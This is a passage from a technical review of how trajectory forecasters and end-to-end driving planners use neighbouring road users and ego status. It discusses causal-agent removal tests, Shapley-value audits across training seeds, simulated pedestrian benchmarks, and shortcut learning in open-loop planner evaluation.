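A further measure takes the distance between the two most similar paths, one from each set. By this measure, Wayformer's forecasts changed less than any other model's, whether the researchers removed non-causal or causal agents. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that it may be less sensitive to removals in general. A benchmark that removes only irrelevant agents would give a perfect score to a forecaster that ignored every neighbour, so its results are informative only alongside a test in which the forecast should change.

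### Why irrelevant agents might change a forecast

One explanation is overfitting to accidental patterns, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. Roelofs and colleagues trained one copy of MultiPath++ for a million steps, although it had begun to overfit at 210,000. The overtrained model was more sensitive to removing non-causal agents, and in one example it predicted that the ego vehicle would slow down when the road became emptier. More training data reduced this sensitivity. For the version trained on all agents, the average absolute change was 0.448 m (37% of its original error) with 10% of the training scenes and 0.226 m (25%) with all of them.

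The forecasts may also change because the altered scenes are unusually empty. Removing the non-causal agents deletes, on average, most of the road users in a scene, and the training data may contain few such scenes. All the models became more sensitive as the researchers removed a larger share of the agents. Randomly dropping agents during training made the models less sensitive, which is consistent with this explanation. It is also consistent with overfitting, because random dropping keeps a model from relying on the same irrelevant cars being present.

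Roelofs and colleagues also suspect that the forecasters use other vehicles to work out where the road is, even though they receive a detailed map. After one removal, some of MultiPath++'s predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road. Ettinger and colleagues' comparison makes this explanation plausible, because information about neighbours improved forecasts much more when the model had no map. The direct evidence is a few examples that Roelofs and colleagues selected because the forecasts had changed so much. An auditor could test the explanation more directly by removing parked cars along the edge of the road and checking whether predicted paths leave the road more often than when the same number of moving cars is removed.

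The way forecasters choose their six paths could explain some of the largest errors. MultiPath++ and Scene Transformer learn from data which manoeuvres to cover, such as turning or going straight. In one scene, removing the non-causal agents made Scene Transformer drop the manoeuvre that the ego vehicle performed. When this happens, minADE rises sharply because no remaining path is close to the true one, even if the other five have hardly moved. In another scene, the model predicted the correct path straight ahead only after the researchers removed the non-causal agents, including one in front of the ego vehicle.

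### Are the labels a fair standard?

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, raise two objections to the benchmark. First, the labels leave out indirect influence, which is common in crowded scenes. Second, labellers judge each agent separately, but the test removes all the non-causal agents together. If either of two pedestrians would be enough to stop the ego vehicle, both can be labelled non-causal. Removing both should then change the forecast, but the benchmark would wrongly count that change as a failure.

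It is unclear how often this happens with the human labels. Roelofs and colleagues used nearly the same example to argue for human labelling, since a person can see that both pedestrians matter and mark them both. But their written instructions define an agent as non-causal if the driver would behave the same whether or not it was there, and a literal-minded labeller could apply that to each pedestrian and mark neither. The inclusive voting rule makes this mistake less likely, because only one of the five labellers would have to mark the pedestrians for them to count.

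An agent can also be useful to a forecaster without influencing the ego vehicle. If many cars nearby are turning into a stadium car park, the ego vehicle is more likely to be going there too, although none of them affects how it drives. When those cars are removed, a good forecaster should assign less probability to the turn. Under the labels, any change would still count as an error, because they measure influence on the driver and not how informative an agent is. Whether such clues are worth using depends on how well they predict motion in new places, which the removal test can't show.

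These objections mainly affect how we interpret small and moderate changes. They can't easily explain why a predicted path would turn off a straight road after irrelevant agents disappear.

### Known answers from simulated pedestrians

Nobody can replay a real traffic scene with one person missing. Rahimi and colleagues therefore built scenes in ORCA, a simulator in which pedestrians walk towards their goals and avoid one another. They ran each scene once in full and once without neighbour $i$, and measured the average distance between the target's two paths:

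$$\mathcal{E}_i = \lVert y_{\varnothing} - y_i \rVert$$

Here $y_{\varnothing}$ is the target's path in the full scene and $y_i$ is its path without the neighbour. A neighbour counted as non-causal if its effect was below 0.02 and causal if it was above 0.1. A causal neighbour was direct if the target could see it at some point, and indirect otherwise. For example, an unseen elderly pedestrian might make somebody else step aside, and that person might then make the target slow down.

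The researchers trained six forecasters on these simulated scenes, then removed one neighbour at a time from the input and compared the shift in the forecast with the true effect. The average causal error over $K$ neighbours is

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Bigl|\,\lVert \hat{y}_{\varnothing} - \hat{y}_i \rVert - \mathcal{E}_i\,\Bigr|$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted path. The error was 0.024 to 0.049 for non-causal neighbours, 0.330 to 0.723 for direct ones and 0.354 to 0.724 for indirect ones. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that forecasters are already partly robust to irrelevant agents, and that their main weakness is underestimating the influence of causal agents, especially indirect ones.

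The small errors for non-causal neighbours are weaker evidence than they seem. A forecaster that ignored all neighbours would never change its forecast, so its error for non-causal ones would equal their true effect, which is below 0.02 by definition. All six forecasters had larger errors. They could also make larger errors with causal neighbours, whose true effects are larger by definition. There is better evidence that forecasters underestimate influence. Rahimi and colleagues plotted estimated effects against true ones for AutoBots, an attention-based forecaster, and most estimates were too low.

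The evidence about indirect influence is more limited. In every model the error was higher for indirect neighbours than for direct ones, but in one the difference was only 0.001. There was also only about one indirect neighbour for every two test scenes. The causal error compares how far the paths move, not in which direction, so it is zero if the target should move half a metre left and the forecast moves half a metre right.

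These results do not contradict those of Roelofs and colleagues, because the tests removed different numbers of agents. Removing one irrelevant pedestrian had little effect in the simulation, and removing a few irrelevant agents from the Waymo scenes had much less effect than removing them all. In the simulator, the target's true path often changed when more than two non-causal neighbours were missing. This supports the objection to removing agents together, but the simulator's labels came only from removing one agent at a time, so the problem may be smaller with human labels.

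The simulated scenes also differ a lot from driving. An average test scene had 13 pedestrians, of whom about eight influenced the target directly and only one or two were non-causal, whereas an average of 87% of agents in the Waymo scenes were non-causal. The simulated scenes also had no parked cars from which a forecaster could infer the shape of a road. ORCA is not very realistic even for pedestrians. Its average error on the ETH-UCY recordings was 1.28 m, about three times the error that Schöller and colleagues reported for constant velocity. Rahimi and colleagues add that limiting what each simulated pedestrian can see may produce unnatural paths.

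They suggest moving to a more advanced simulator such as *CausalCity* (2021), which simulates vehicles with known causal links. In experiments there, methods for recovering causal links did worse with more cars and when a smaller proportion of the cars were linked. This suggests that the task will be harder on real roads, since Waymo's scenes have many agents and few causal ones.

### Later work with the human labels

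Researchers have continued to use the Waymo labels despite these objections. In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) used them to evaluate TrafficBots V1.5, a learned traffic simulator. They forced the ego vehicle to repeat its recorded path while the model controlled all the other agents, then measured how much their realism score changed. The average absolute change was 0.025 for the agents that Waymo's simulation challenge normally scores and 0.042 for the labelled causal agents.

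This offers some independent support for the labels. People had marked these agents because they might influence the ego vehicle, and the simulated behaviour of the same agents was more sensitive to the ego vehicle's actions. Schofield and colleagues expected this because influence between road users is usually mutual. But causal agents are also closer to the ego vehicle than most agents, and closeness alone might explain part of the difference.

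Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) used the labels to build a harder test in *ControlledShifts*. They set aside the 15% of scenes with the most non-causal agents, trained forecasters on the rest, and then removed the non-causal agents from the scenes they had set aside. On these scenes, minADE was 23% to 35% higher than on ordinary validation scenes for four attention-based forecasters, and 6% higher for a simple model that received only the ego vehicle's own track. Removing agents could not have affected the simple model, so the scenes themselves must have been harder for it to predict.

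The simple model's error rose by 0.31 m, more than Wayformer's 0.21 m. Its percentage increase looks small because its original error was much larger, at 4.82 m against 0.92 m. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the other forecasters' extra error came from the missing agents. Testing the same crowded scenes before and after the removal, as Roelofs and colleagues did, would isolate the effect of the missing agents.

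Jost and colleagues call the labels subjective and say that labelling large datasets this way would take too much work. They still use the existing labels, along with Shapley values they calculate for each agent, to check which agents current forecasters rely on.

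## Auditing current models agent by agent and across training runs

Jost and colleagues used the Waymo labels in one part of a wider audit, which they released in April 2026. They calculated a Shapley value for every neighbour in a scene and repeated this on several copies of the same network. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights.

The audit covers five forecasters. QEANet and LAformer predict one vehicle at a time on nuScenes, while MTR and EDA predict one road user at a time on Waymo. Jost and colleagues trained five copies of each of these four models, using a fifth of the Waymo data for MTR and EDA to save computation. They trained three copies of BeTop, which predicts two interacting road users jointly, on the full Waymo data.

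They mostly calculated the Shapley values from NLL. They call a helpful neighbour, which lowers the NLL, a Super Agent, and a harmful one, which raises it, a Confounding Agent.

### Adding neighbours one at a time

An insertion test starts with no neighbours in the scene, adds them back in order of their Shapley values, from most helpful to most harmful, and scores the forecast after each addition. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the test in 2018 to check attribution methods for image classifiers. If a method ranks the parts of an image well, the classifier's output should improve quickly as the top-ranked parts appear. Jost and colleagues use it to see how many neighbours help a forecast and how many make it worse.

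Suppose a forecast has an NLL of 10.0 with no neighbours (the numbers are invented). Adding a car that is cutting in lowers it to 8.6, and then adding a cyclist lowers it to 8.3. Adding three parked cars changes nothing. A van on a side street then raises it to 8.9, and a distant bus raises it to 9.5. Plotted against the number of neighbours, the NLL is U-shaped, and an auditor who compared only the first and last values would conclude that neighbours hardly matter.

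Jost and colleagues found this pattern for QEANet on nuScenes. The average NLL was 21.0 without neighbours, 18.3 with only the helpful ones and 20.1 with all of them. Adding the harmful neighbours cancelled about two-thirds of the gain from the helpful ones. For LAformer, the three values were 38.5, 32.2 and 36.9, so the harmful neighbours cancelled about three-quarters of the gain.

### Average error with and without neighbours

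The next table gives minADE in metres for all five models. The last column shows how much the error rises when all neighbours are removed from the trained model's input.

| Model | Scenes | All neighbours | Only helpful ones | None | Rise without neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes, best of 10 paths | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 | 6% |
| LAformer | nuScenes, best of 10 paths | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 | 8% |
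| MTR | Waymo, at most 24 agents | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 | 28% |
| EDA | Waymo, at most 24 agents | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 | 25% |
| BeTop | Waymo, interactive scenes | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 | 24% |

Jost and colleagues do not state the number of paths behind the Waymo scores, though Waymo's challenge allows six. Because of the 24-agent limit, the rows for MTR and EDA do not cover crowded junctions. For BeTop, they removed all road users except the two targets. Each target's interaction partner therefore stayed in the input, and the 24% measures only the contribution of the other road users.

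All five models lose accuracy without neighbours, unlike the forecasters in the 2021 audit, whose errors on nuScenes hardly changed. The newer models may make better use of neighbours, but part of the difference could come from their longer prediction horizon on nuScenes, which is six seconds, compared with three for Trajectron++.

The nuScenes figures also depend heavily on how many predicted paths count. With five paths instead of ten, removing the neighbours raises QEANet's error by 9% and LAformer's by 19%. The forecaster's ranking of its paths matters more when fewer count, and neighbours seem to help with that ranking. Jost and colleagues suggest that LAformer uses neighbours less because its design concentrates on filtering out irrelevant lanes. This is hard to reconcile with the five-path score, where LAformer's error rises about twice as much as QEANet's.

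Jost and colleagues write that harmful neighbours often cancel the benefit of the helpful ones. The table supports this only for some models. In minADE, harmful neighbours cancel 59% of the gain for QEANet, 46% for LAformer and 25% for BeTop, but only about 3% for MTR and EDA. For MTR, the difference between using all neighbours and only the helpful ones is 0.005 m, while the standard deviation across the five copies is 0.026 m. The limit of 24 agents may have left fewer harmful neighbours to find. Many neighbours in the Waymo scenes may also worsen the probabilities without worsening the best path, but the published Waymo results do not include NLL.

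### How much of the rise comes from empty scenes

Part of the rise may come from the unfamiliarity of an empty street rather than from the missing information. Differences between copies of the same model suggest that this happened on Waymo. When all neighbours were present, EDA's five copies were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.003 m. Without neighbours, the standard deviation grew to 0.050 m. For MTR, it grew from 0.026 to 0.085 m, and the standard deviation of the miss rate grew from 0.3 to 5.9 percentage points.

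Networks that produce similar predictions on familiar inputs often diverge on unfamiliar ones, because training didn't determine what they should predict there. The copies could also differ in how much they learned to depend on neighbours, which would also widen the spread. On nuScenes the spread barely changed, from 0.010 to 0.014 m for QEANet and from 0.012 to 0.013 m for LAformer, so this particular warning sign is absent there.

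Retraining gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. In the Waymo comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, among forecasters with a map, one trained without neighbours had an error 13% higher than one trained with them. That is about half the 25% to 28% rise for MTR and EDA. The comparison is loose because Ettinger and colleagues used a much simpler recurrent network, but it would be a mistake to read the 25% to 28% as the value of the information in the neighbours' tracks.

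Adding random noise had a much smaller effect than removal. When Jost and colleagues added noise to the input tracks of the nuScenes models, the average absolute change in minADE was 0.75% for QEANet and 1.06% for LAformer, and about twice that when they doubled the noise. These forecasters therefore tolerate some measurement error, and their sensitivity to removal doesn't reflect a general sensitivity to any change in the input.

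### Choosing neighbours when the true path is known

QEANet's error falls from 1.053 to 0.961 m when only the helpful neighbours remain. Jost and colleagues identified these neighbours by comparing forecasts with the true path, then scored the forecasts against the same path. No forecaster could achieve this reduction while driving, because the selection requires the true path. Jost and colleagues acknowledge this requirement and say that the selection also depends on the model and the error measure.

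Part of the improvement would appear even if the neighbours carried no information. If each of 20 neighbours changed the NLL by 0.1, up or down at random, and the changes added together, they would cancel on average with all 20 present. Keeping only the ten or so that happened to lower the NLL would reduce it by about 1.0. The insertion curve is U-shaped partly for the same reason, since the test adds neighbours in the order of their contributions measured on that same scene.

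A fairer test would use one trained copy to choose the neighbours and score the forecasts of another. If a neighbour's track contains information about the target's future, it should usually help both copies. A stricter test would train a small network to pick out helpful neighbours from past motion alone, then try it on new scenes. The remaining improvement would show how much error a forecaster could avoid in practice. For QEANet, this improvement would probably be much smaller than 0.092 m, because the copies hardly agree on which neighbours are helpful.

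Measuring how far the forecast moves, rather than whether it improves, doesn't require a true path. *What Do They See?* (2026) does this for a driving planner by deleting one object at a time from the camera image.

The comparison between training and validation scenes is better evidence that QEANet misuses some neighbours. Jost and colleagues drew the insertion curve for both. Adding the harmful neighbours at the end raised the error only a little in the training scenes, but almost cancelled the benefit of the helpful ones in the validation scenes, which the network had never seen. They used the true path in the same way for both curves, so the automatic part of the improvement should be present in both and cannot easily explain the difference.

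Overfitting explains the difference well. During training, a network can lower its error by adjusting its response to neighbours whose tracks happen to fit the recorded outcome, such as parked cars in a particular arrangement. In a new scene, the same response is about as likely to hurt as to help. Jost and colleagues also interpret the result as a hint of overfitting on irrelevant information. The result comes from one model on nuScenes, and the much smaller harm to MTR and EDA could mean that Waymo's larger dataset leaves less room for accidental patterns. But dataset size is probably not the full explanation, because BeTop trained on all of Waymo's data and still did 8% better with only the helpful neighbours.

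### One network, five training runs

To test whether a neighbour's influence is stable, Jost and colleagues counted how often it was helpful across $N$ versions of the audit:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\phi_{i,j} < 0\right)$$

$\phi_{i,j}$ is the Shapley value of neighbour $i$ in version $j$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the neighbour lowered the NLL and 0 otherwise. $r_i$ is 1 if the neighbour lowered the NLL in all five versions and 0 if it did so in none.

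They calculated this rate for QEANet on nuScenes in two ways. First, they ran one trained copy five times with different inference seeds, which change only the random numbers the model uses while forecasting. Most neighbours were helpful in all five runs or harmful in all five. Second, they compared five copies trained from different seeds. The rates then closely followed a random baseline, as if each neighbour had been labelled helpful or harmful at random for each copy.

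If each copy's result for a neighbour were a fair coin flip, all five copies would agree only 6% of the time and would split three to two 63% of the time.

The Shapley estimates are stable across inference seeds, so they are not simply noise from random sampling, but the neighbours' labels could still be wrong. Every run uses the same network and the same true path. If the network shifts its forecast to the left in response to an irrelevant van, and the target happened to go left, the van will look helpful each time.

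The disagreement between training runs is more troubling, partly because ordinary benchmark scores cannot detect it. A neighbour that improves the forecast in one copy of QEANet often worsens it in another, yet all five copies have almost the same minADE, with a standard deviation of about 1% of the average.

However, the rate $r_i$ ignores the size of an influence. A parked car that changes the NLL by 0.001 counts as much as a car cutting in that changes it by 2. If only three of 20 neighbours mattered and all copies used those three correctly, but the copies' tiny responses to the other 17 differed in sign, the overall distribution would still look close to random even though the disagreement was harmless. High agreement within one copy doesn't rule this out, since a network's response to a parked car can be tiny and still have the same sign in every run.

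Redundancy can also produce harmless disagreement between copies of a model. If two cars in a queue both show that the traffic ahead is stopping, one copy may learn to use the nearer car and another the car in front of it. Both would forecast the stop correctly, but their attributions would differ.

A more informative audit would therefore compare the Shapley values themselves across copies, or check whether the copies agree on the most helpful neighbour in each scene. The simulated pedestrians of Rahimi and colleagues would suit this test. Their simulator has no random variation and gives the true effect of each neighbour, so an auditor could compare only the neighbours that really influence the target. So far, the seed experiment shows that the sign of a typical neighbour's influence depends on the training run, but not whether the copies also disagree about the few road users that matter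 most.

### Large effects with unreliable signs

Jost and colleagues next compared the agreement rates for MTR with the human labels. Causal agents were only slightly more likely than chance to lower the NLL, and non-causal agents followed the random baseline. They conclude that the model does not prioritize the road users that influence the target.

Their removal experiment seems to contradict this. The table shows the average absolute change in minADE as a share of the original error.

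| Model | Causal agents removed | Non-causal agents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% | 12.7% |
| EDA | 72.7% | 17.0% |

Both findings can be true because one concerns the direction of the effect and the other its size. Another example with invented numbers has 100 scenes, each with one causal car and one non-causal car. Removing the causal car makes the forecast 1.2 m worse in 55 scenes and 0.8 m better in the other 45. Removing the non-causal car makes it 0.1 m worse in half of the scenes and 0.1 m better in the rest. The causal car helps the forecast in 55% of scenes, hardly more than the 50% for the non-causal car. But the average absolute change is 1.02 m for the causal car and 0.1 m for the non-causal car.

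MTR thus responds much more strongly to the road users that people considered relevant, even though they are a small minority in most scenes. Its weakness is in what it infers from them. Some of these errors are unavoidable because the labels include road users that might have mattered but did not.

The two experiments differ in more than sign. The Shapley values are computed from NLL and credit each neighbour separately, whereas the removal test uses minADE and deletes a whole group at once, including neighbours that duplicate one another's information. Distance may also explain part of MTR's stronger response to causal agents, as it might have in the study by Roelofs and colleagues.

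Where all five copies of MTR agreed on an agent's effect on NLL, however, the harm from irrelevant road users was larger than the benefit from relevant ones. Non-causal agents that were harmful in all five copies had an average Shapley value above 4, a large increase in NLL, while causal agents that were helpful in all five averaged only about −0.5. A few very bad forecasts can dominate an average NLL, so this gap may come from a small number of scenes in which the model gave almost no probability to what happened. The small effect of non-causal agents on minADE would fit that explanation.

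The removal figures suggest that forecasters have improved since the 2022 results. Roelofs and colleagues found that deleting causal agents had at most 1.2 times the effect of deleting all non-causal ones. For MTR and EDA, the ratio is between four and five. Deleting non-causal agents also has a smaller effect, at 13% and 17% of the original error, compared with 25% to 38% in the six older models. Jost and colleagues trained their models on less data, which would normally make such sensitivity worse. But the studies share no model and may differ in details such as the choice of scenes or the way of deleting tracks, so confirming the improvement would require testing old and new forecasters under one procedure.

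### What other recent studies found

Few other studies measure how much current forecasters rely on individual neighbours. Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, note that researchers still rarely apply explanation methods to the strongest forecasters. They examined a half-size version of Wayformer using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the forecaster's internal summary of a scene as a combination of a few features from a large set. Their autoencoder used at most 128 of its 49,152 features at once.

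One feature responded most strongly to dense traffic with pedestrians on the pavement, and another to left turns. When the researchers artificially raised the left-turn feature, the predicted paths shifted to the left regardless of the scene. A third feature seemed specific to a single scenario, which Motzkus and colleagues read as a possible sign of overfitting. Overfitting would fit the gap between QEANet's training and validation curves, but this is only one of the nearly 27,000 features that were ever active. The study doesn't measure the effect of any single neighbour, but an auditor could extend it by deleting one road user at a time and recording which features change.

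*Recall to Predict* (2026) appears to reverse the usual order of importance between a target's own history and its neighbours. Its forecaster starts from a bank of stored motions and adapts them to the scene with learned queries over the encoded road users. These queries drew more information from neighbours than from the target's own history, but a removal test might give a different ranking. The stored motions may already supply much of what the target's history would otherwise provide, leaving the queries to add the influence of other road users.

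Collision rates provide a check that doesn't require attribution. Navarro and colleagues counted how often a predicted path came within 0.25 m of another road user's recorded path in unmodified scenes. This happened in 4.6% of test scenes for a simple model given only the ego vehicle's own track. AutoBot, which also receives neighbours and a map, had a lower rate of 1.6%. Three larger models with the same kinds of input did worse than the simple model, at 5.6% for a reduced version of MTR, 6.1% for Wayformer and 6.9% for Scene Transformer.

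Differences in accuracy may confound the collision comparison, so it may not show that the larger models ignore the cars around them. The simple model's best path ended 10.7 m from the truth on average, against 2.3 to 4.3 m for the three larger models. A path that leaves the road will seldom meet another car, because the other cars are in the lanes that accurate paths follow. However, AutoBot, with a final error of 2.5 m, was fairly accurate and still avoided most of these conflicts. Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per benchmark, so their figures do not measure how much the collision rates vary between training runs.

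Two studies that retrained their models found different gains from including neighbours. In *Three-Step Hierarchical Transformer for Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2026), adding other pedestrians to a model that used only tracks lowered its error on the JTA dataset by 24%, from 1.35 to 1.02, far more than any effect on the ETH-UCY recordings. However, JTA comes from a video game whose pedestrians follow programmed rules, which may be easier to learn than the behaviour of real people.

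The other study, *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (2025), compared ways of representing interactions between road users in a joint forecaster, for example by encoding which of two agents crosses the other's path. It found that relying on the network to learn interactions from the training data was often not enough for good forecasts. Explicit crossing rules generally helped, but in some cases, such as the INTERACTION dataset and one roundabout in the rounD dataset, alternatives did better, including the assumption that road users move independently.

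That last result complicates any simple account of neighbour use, because vehicles at a roundabout clearly interact. Apparently, a rule that misdescribes who yields to whom can be worse than no rule. The neighbours that made predictions worse in the audit by Jost and colleagues may have done so for a similar reason, except that those forecasters learned the wrong relationships from data.

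## Auditing planners that predict the ego vehicle's own path

A driving planner outputs a path that the ego vehicle then follows. Its network can be much like a forecaster's, and researchers often score it the same way, by comparing its path with what a human driver did in a recording. In this open-loop scoring, the planner's input history comes from the human driver, and that history is enough to predict most of what happens in the next three seconds. A car that has just begun to brake will usually keep braking, whatever made its driver brake.

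In closed-loop scoring, the planner drives in a simulator and replans as the scene changes, so its speed and past path result from its own earlier decisions. If it has not yet braked for a stopped van, its past motion gives no sign that it should, and it has to get that information from its surroundings.

Researchers call the car's current speed, acceleration and rotation its ego status. Many also include the navigation command, such as "turn left".

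### Planning without cameras

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested how well a planner can score without camera or laser data. Their AD-MLP is a small feed-forward network that receives the car's past path, speed and similar measurements. On nuScenes, it performed about as well as planners that process sensor data, and its average distance error was about 20% lower.

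Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, corrected this comparison. They fixed a known issue in AD-MLP and removed the vehicle's past path from its input, because a human had driven that path and it might leak information about the correct answer. The other planners in the comparison did not receive that path either. The corrected network, Ego-MLP, uses only speed, acceleration, yaw angle and the driving command.

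The table compares it with two camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, each with and without ego status. The errors are averages over horizons of one, two and three seconds. The last column gives the share of predicted paths that hit a road boundary, a measure that Li and colleagues added.

| Planner | Error | Collisions | Road boundary hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
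| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

Ego-MLP has the lowest distance error, although it cannot detect other road users. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, since 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead. Even the rule of continuing at the current speed has a lower error than either camera-only planner.

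UniAD and VAD with ego status do better on the boundary measure, as expected of planners that perceive the road. But this measure also has a weakness, because a predicted path with almost no movement will rarely reach a boundary.

Averaging results over mostly straight driving can also hide the benefit of map perception. Li and colleagues added a map-perception task to a simple camera-based planner that did not use ego status. The planner's collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turn commands but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on commands to go straight. The overall rate rose because turns made up only 13% of the evaluation data.

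The audit also found that ego status enters both UniAD and VAD through their camera encoder, BEVFormer, which adds it to its representation of the scene. This route was missed in earlier comparisons. The published UniAD therefore used ego status even though its planning module did not receive it directly, so auditors who delete an input at one point in a network need to check that it doesn't enter at another. Removing ego status from the encoder raised the error from 0.66 to 1.03 m, while a separate test showed almost no effect on object detection.

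### Blank cameras and false speeds

Ego-MLP scores well on nuScenes without cameras, but VAD may still use its cameras. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the inputs of a trained VAD model that had access to ego status.

With blank images, VAD could no longer detect anything, yet its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. Its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and its boundary rate from 2.47% to 3.71%. These increases are small in absolute terms, but they show that the cameras contributed something. In a version of VAD without ego status, blank images raised the planning error from 1.25 to 4.33 m and the collision rate from 1.09% to 7.63%. The same architecture depends heavily on its cameras when it lacks ego status, which is easier to use.

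False speeds had a much larger effect. When the researchers gave VAD a speed of zero, it planned to stay almost where it was, and its error rose to 6.16 m. The error was 3.19 m when the given speed was half the true speed and 3.20 m when it was one and a half times the true speed. Halving the mistake in the speed roughly halved the error, as it would if the planner simply multiplied speed by time.

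The two tests are not equivalent, though, because a blank image removes information, whereas a false speed supplies wrong information. Given a false speed, any planner that relies on the reported speed would plan a path of the wrong length, even if it also uses its images to respond to other road users. The false-speed test shows that VAD doesn't use its images to correct the reported speed, but not whether it would brake for a pedestrian when the reported speed is right.

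### Causal confusion and the copycat problem

Most of these planners learn by imitation, meaning they are trained to reproduce what a human driver did in each recorded situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a characteristic failure of this method. In its example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that receives the light as input can learn to brake only when the light is on, because this rule fits the recordings very well. But braking is what turns the light on, so a network that follows this rule will never start to brake. Covering the light can therefore make the network drive better, even though it removes information.

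Past motion can mislead a planner in the same way as the dashboard light. Wen and colleagues (2020) called this the copycat problem, in which a network infers the expert's previous action from a series of observations and repeats it.

Suppose a recorded driver approaches a stopped van and makes 20 decisions, one every half second. She keeps her speed for the first 12 and brakes for the last eight. A planner that always repeats the previous action makes one mistake on this recording.

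| Decision | Human driver | Copying planner, scored on the recording | Copying planner, driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Keeps speed | Keeps speed | Keeps speed |
| 13 | Brakes | Keeps speed (wrong) | Keeps speed |
| 14 | Brakes | Brakes | Keeps speed |
| 15 | Brakes | Brakes | Keeps speed |

At decision 14 in the recording, the planner's history contains the human's braking, so copying it gives the right answer. When the planner drives, the history contains its own decision to keep going, so it repeats that decision and hits the van.

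Copying the previous decision is correct for 18 of the 19 decisions that have a predecessor, or 95%. The planner could get the remaining one right if it also learned to detect the van in an image and judge its distance, so training still rewards it for using the image, but only on one decision in 19.

AD-MLP performs badly when it has to control the car. It completed none of the 220 simulated routes in Bench2Drive, which are built around traffic interactions. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested it on another closed-loop benchmark, where it had a success rate of 1.0% and the highest open-loop error of the planners tested. *DriveE2E* attributes the difference from the nuScenes results to the wider range of driving behaviour in its own benchmark. So more varied recordings can expose a weak planner even without closed-loop scoring, although they cannot show how the planner's mistakes would affect its later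 inputs.

### What newer benchmarks require

NAVSIM lies between the two kinds of scoring. The planner receives one recorded moment and outputs a four-second path, which a simulator executes. The score, out of 100, combines penalties for collisions and leaving the road with measures of progress, safety margin and comfort. Other road users repeat their recorded movements in the first version and react in the second, which also adds a stage that starts from slightly different positions.

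NAVSIM's developers removed many trivial scenes, and simple planners that use only ego status do much worse on NAVSIM than on nuScenes. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) asked whether a planner now has to see the current traffic to score well. They replaced the current images in DrivoR, a camera-based planner, with encoded images from up to ten earlier drives within 20 m of the same place. These can show the road layout, the crossings and how busy the place usually is, but not the cars and pedestrians present now or the current state of a traffic light.

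| Input | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego status and cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 | 30.5% |
| Ego status and memories | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 | 9.5% |
| Ego status and detailed map | 86.6 | 40.8 | | |
| Ego status only | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 | 2.4% |

On NAVSIM v1, memories recover 88% of the difference between using ego status alone and using ego status with cameras. On Bench2Drive, they recover 47% of the difference in driving score.

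Ego status helps explain the high NAVSIM scores. When the planner with memories stopped for a crossing or a red light, the recorded car had usually already started to brake. The planner combined that clue with its memory of the crossing and kept braking. It also drove cautiously, which reduces the number of encounters in four seconds. On Bench2Drive, every route starts with the car standing still, so the initial ego status contains no information about what a human driver intended.

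Löwens and colleagues trained the planner to use memories, so their result is about what NAVSIM requires. The original DrivoR may well use its cameras to follow the current traffic, but its NAVSIM score is weak evidence that it does. Memorised test locations probably don't explain that score, because the camera-based planner did slightly better in Pittsburgh after the researchers removed all Pittsburgh scenes from the training data.

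Longer drives don't solve the problem if little happens during them. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark with mostly straight routes, the planner scored 32.2 with memories and 36.4 with cameras, even though episodes lasted up to 56 seconds. On RealEngine, which allowed tests with artificially inserted road users, it scored 53.8 with cameras, 39.2 with only ego status and 28.1 with memories. Knowing the road layout may have led the planner to drive forward into road users it couldn't see, although 21 test scenes are too few to be sure.

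### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and outputs a driving path, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. These models build on networks trained on very large amounts of images and text, so one might expect them to make better use of what the cameras show.

He, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Impromptu-VLA in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* The model receives one front-camera image and a text prompt with the ego vehicle's status and past three seconds of motion. Removing the image raised its open-loop error on nuScenes by only 7%, from 0.311 to 0.333 m, and lowered its safety score by 15% in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test of dangerous encounters.

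The 15% drop in the safety score from removing the image is hard to interpret. Reducing the image's resolution by 90% lowered the score by 31.5%, about twice as much. Shuffling large blocks of the encoded image raised it by 8%. A misleading image may harm performance more than having no image, and some of these differences may be due to chance. The model also collided in 76.6% of scenarios with its normal input, which leaves limited room for it to do worse.

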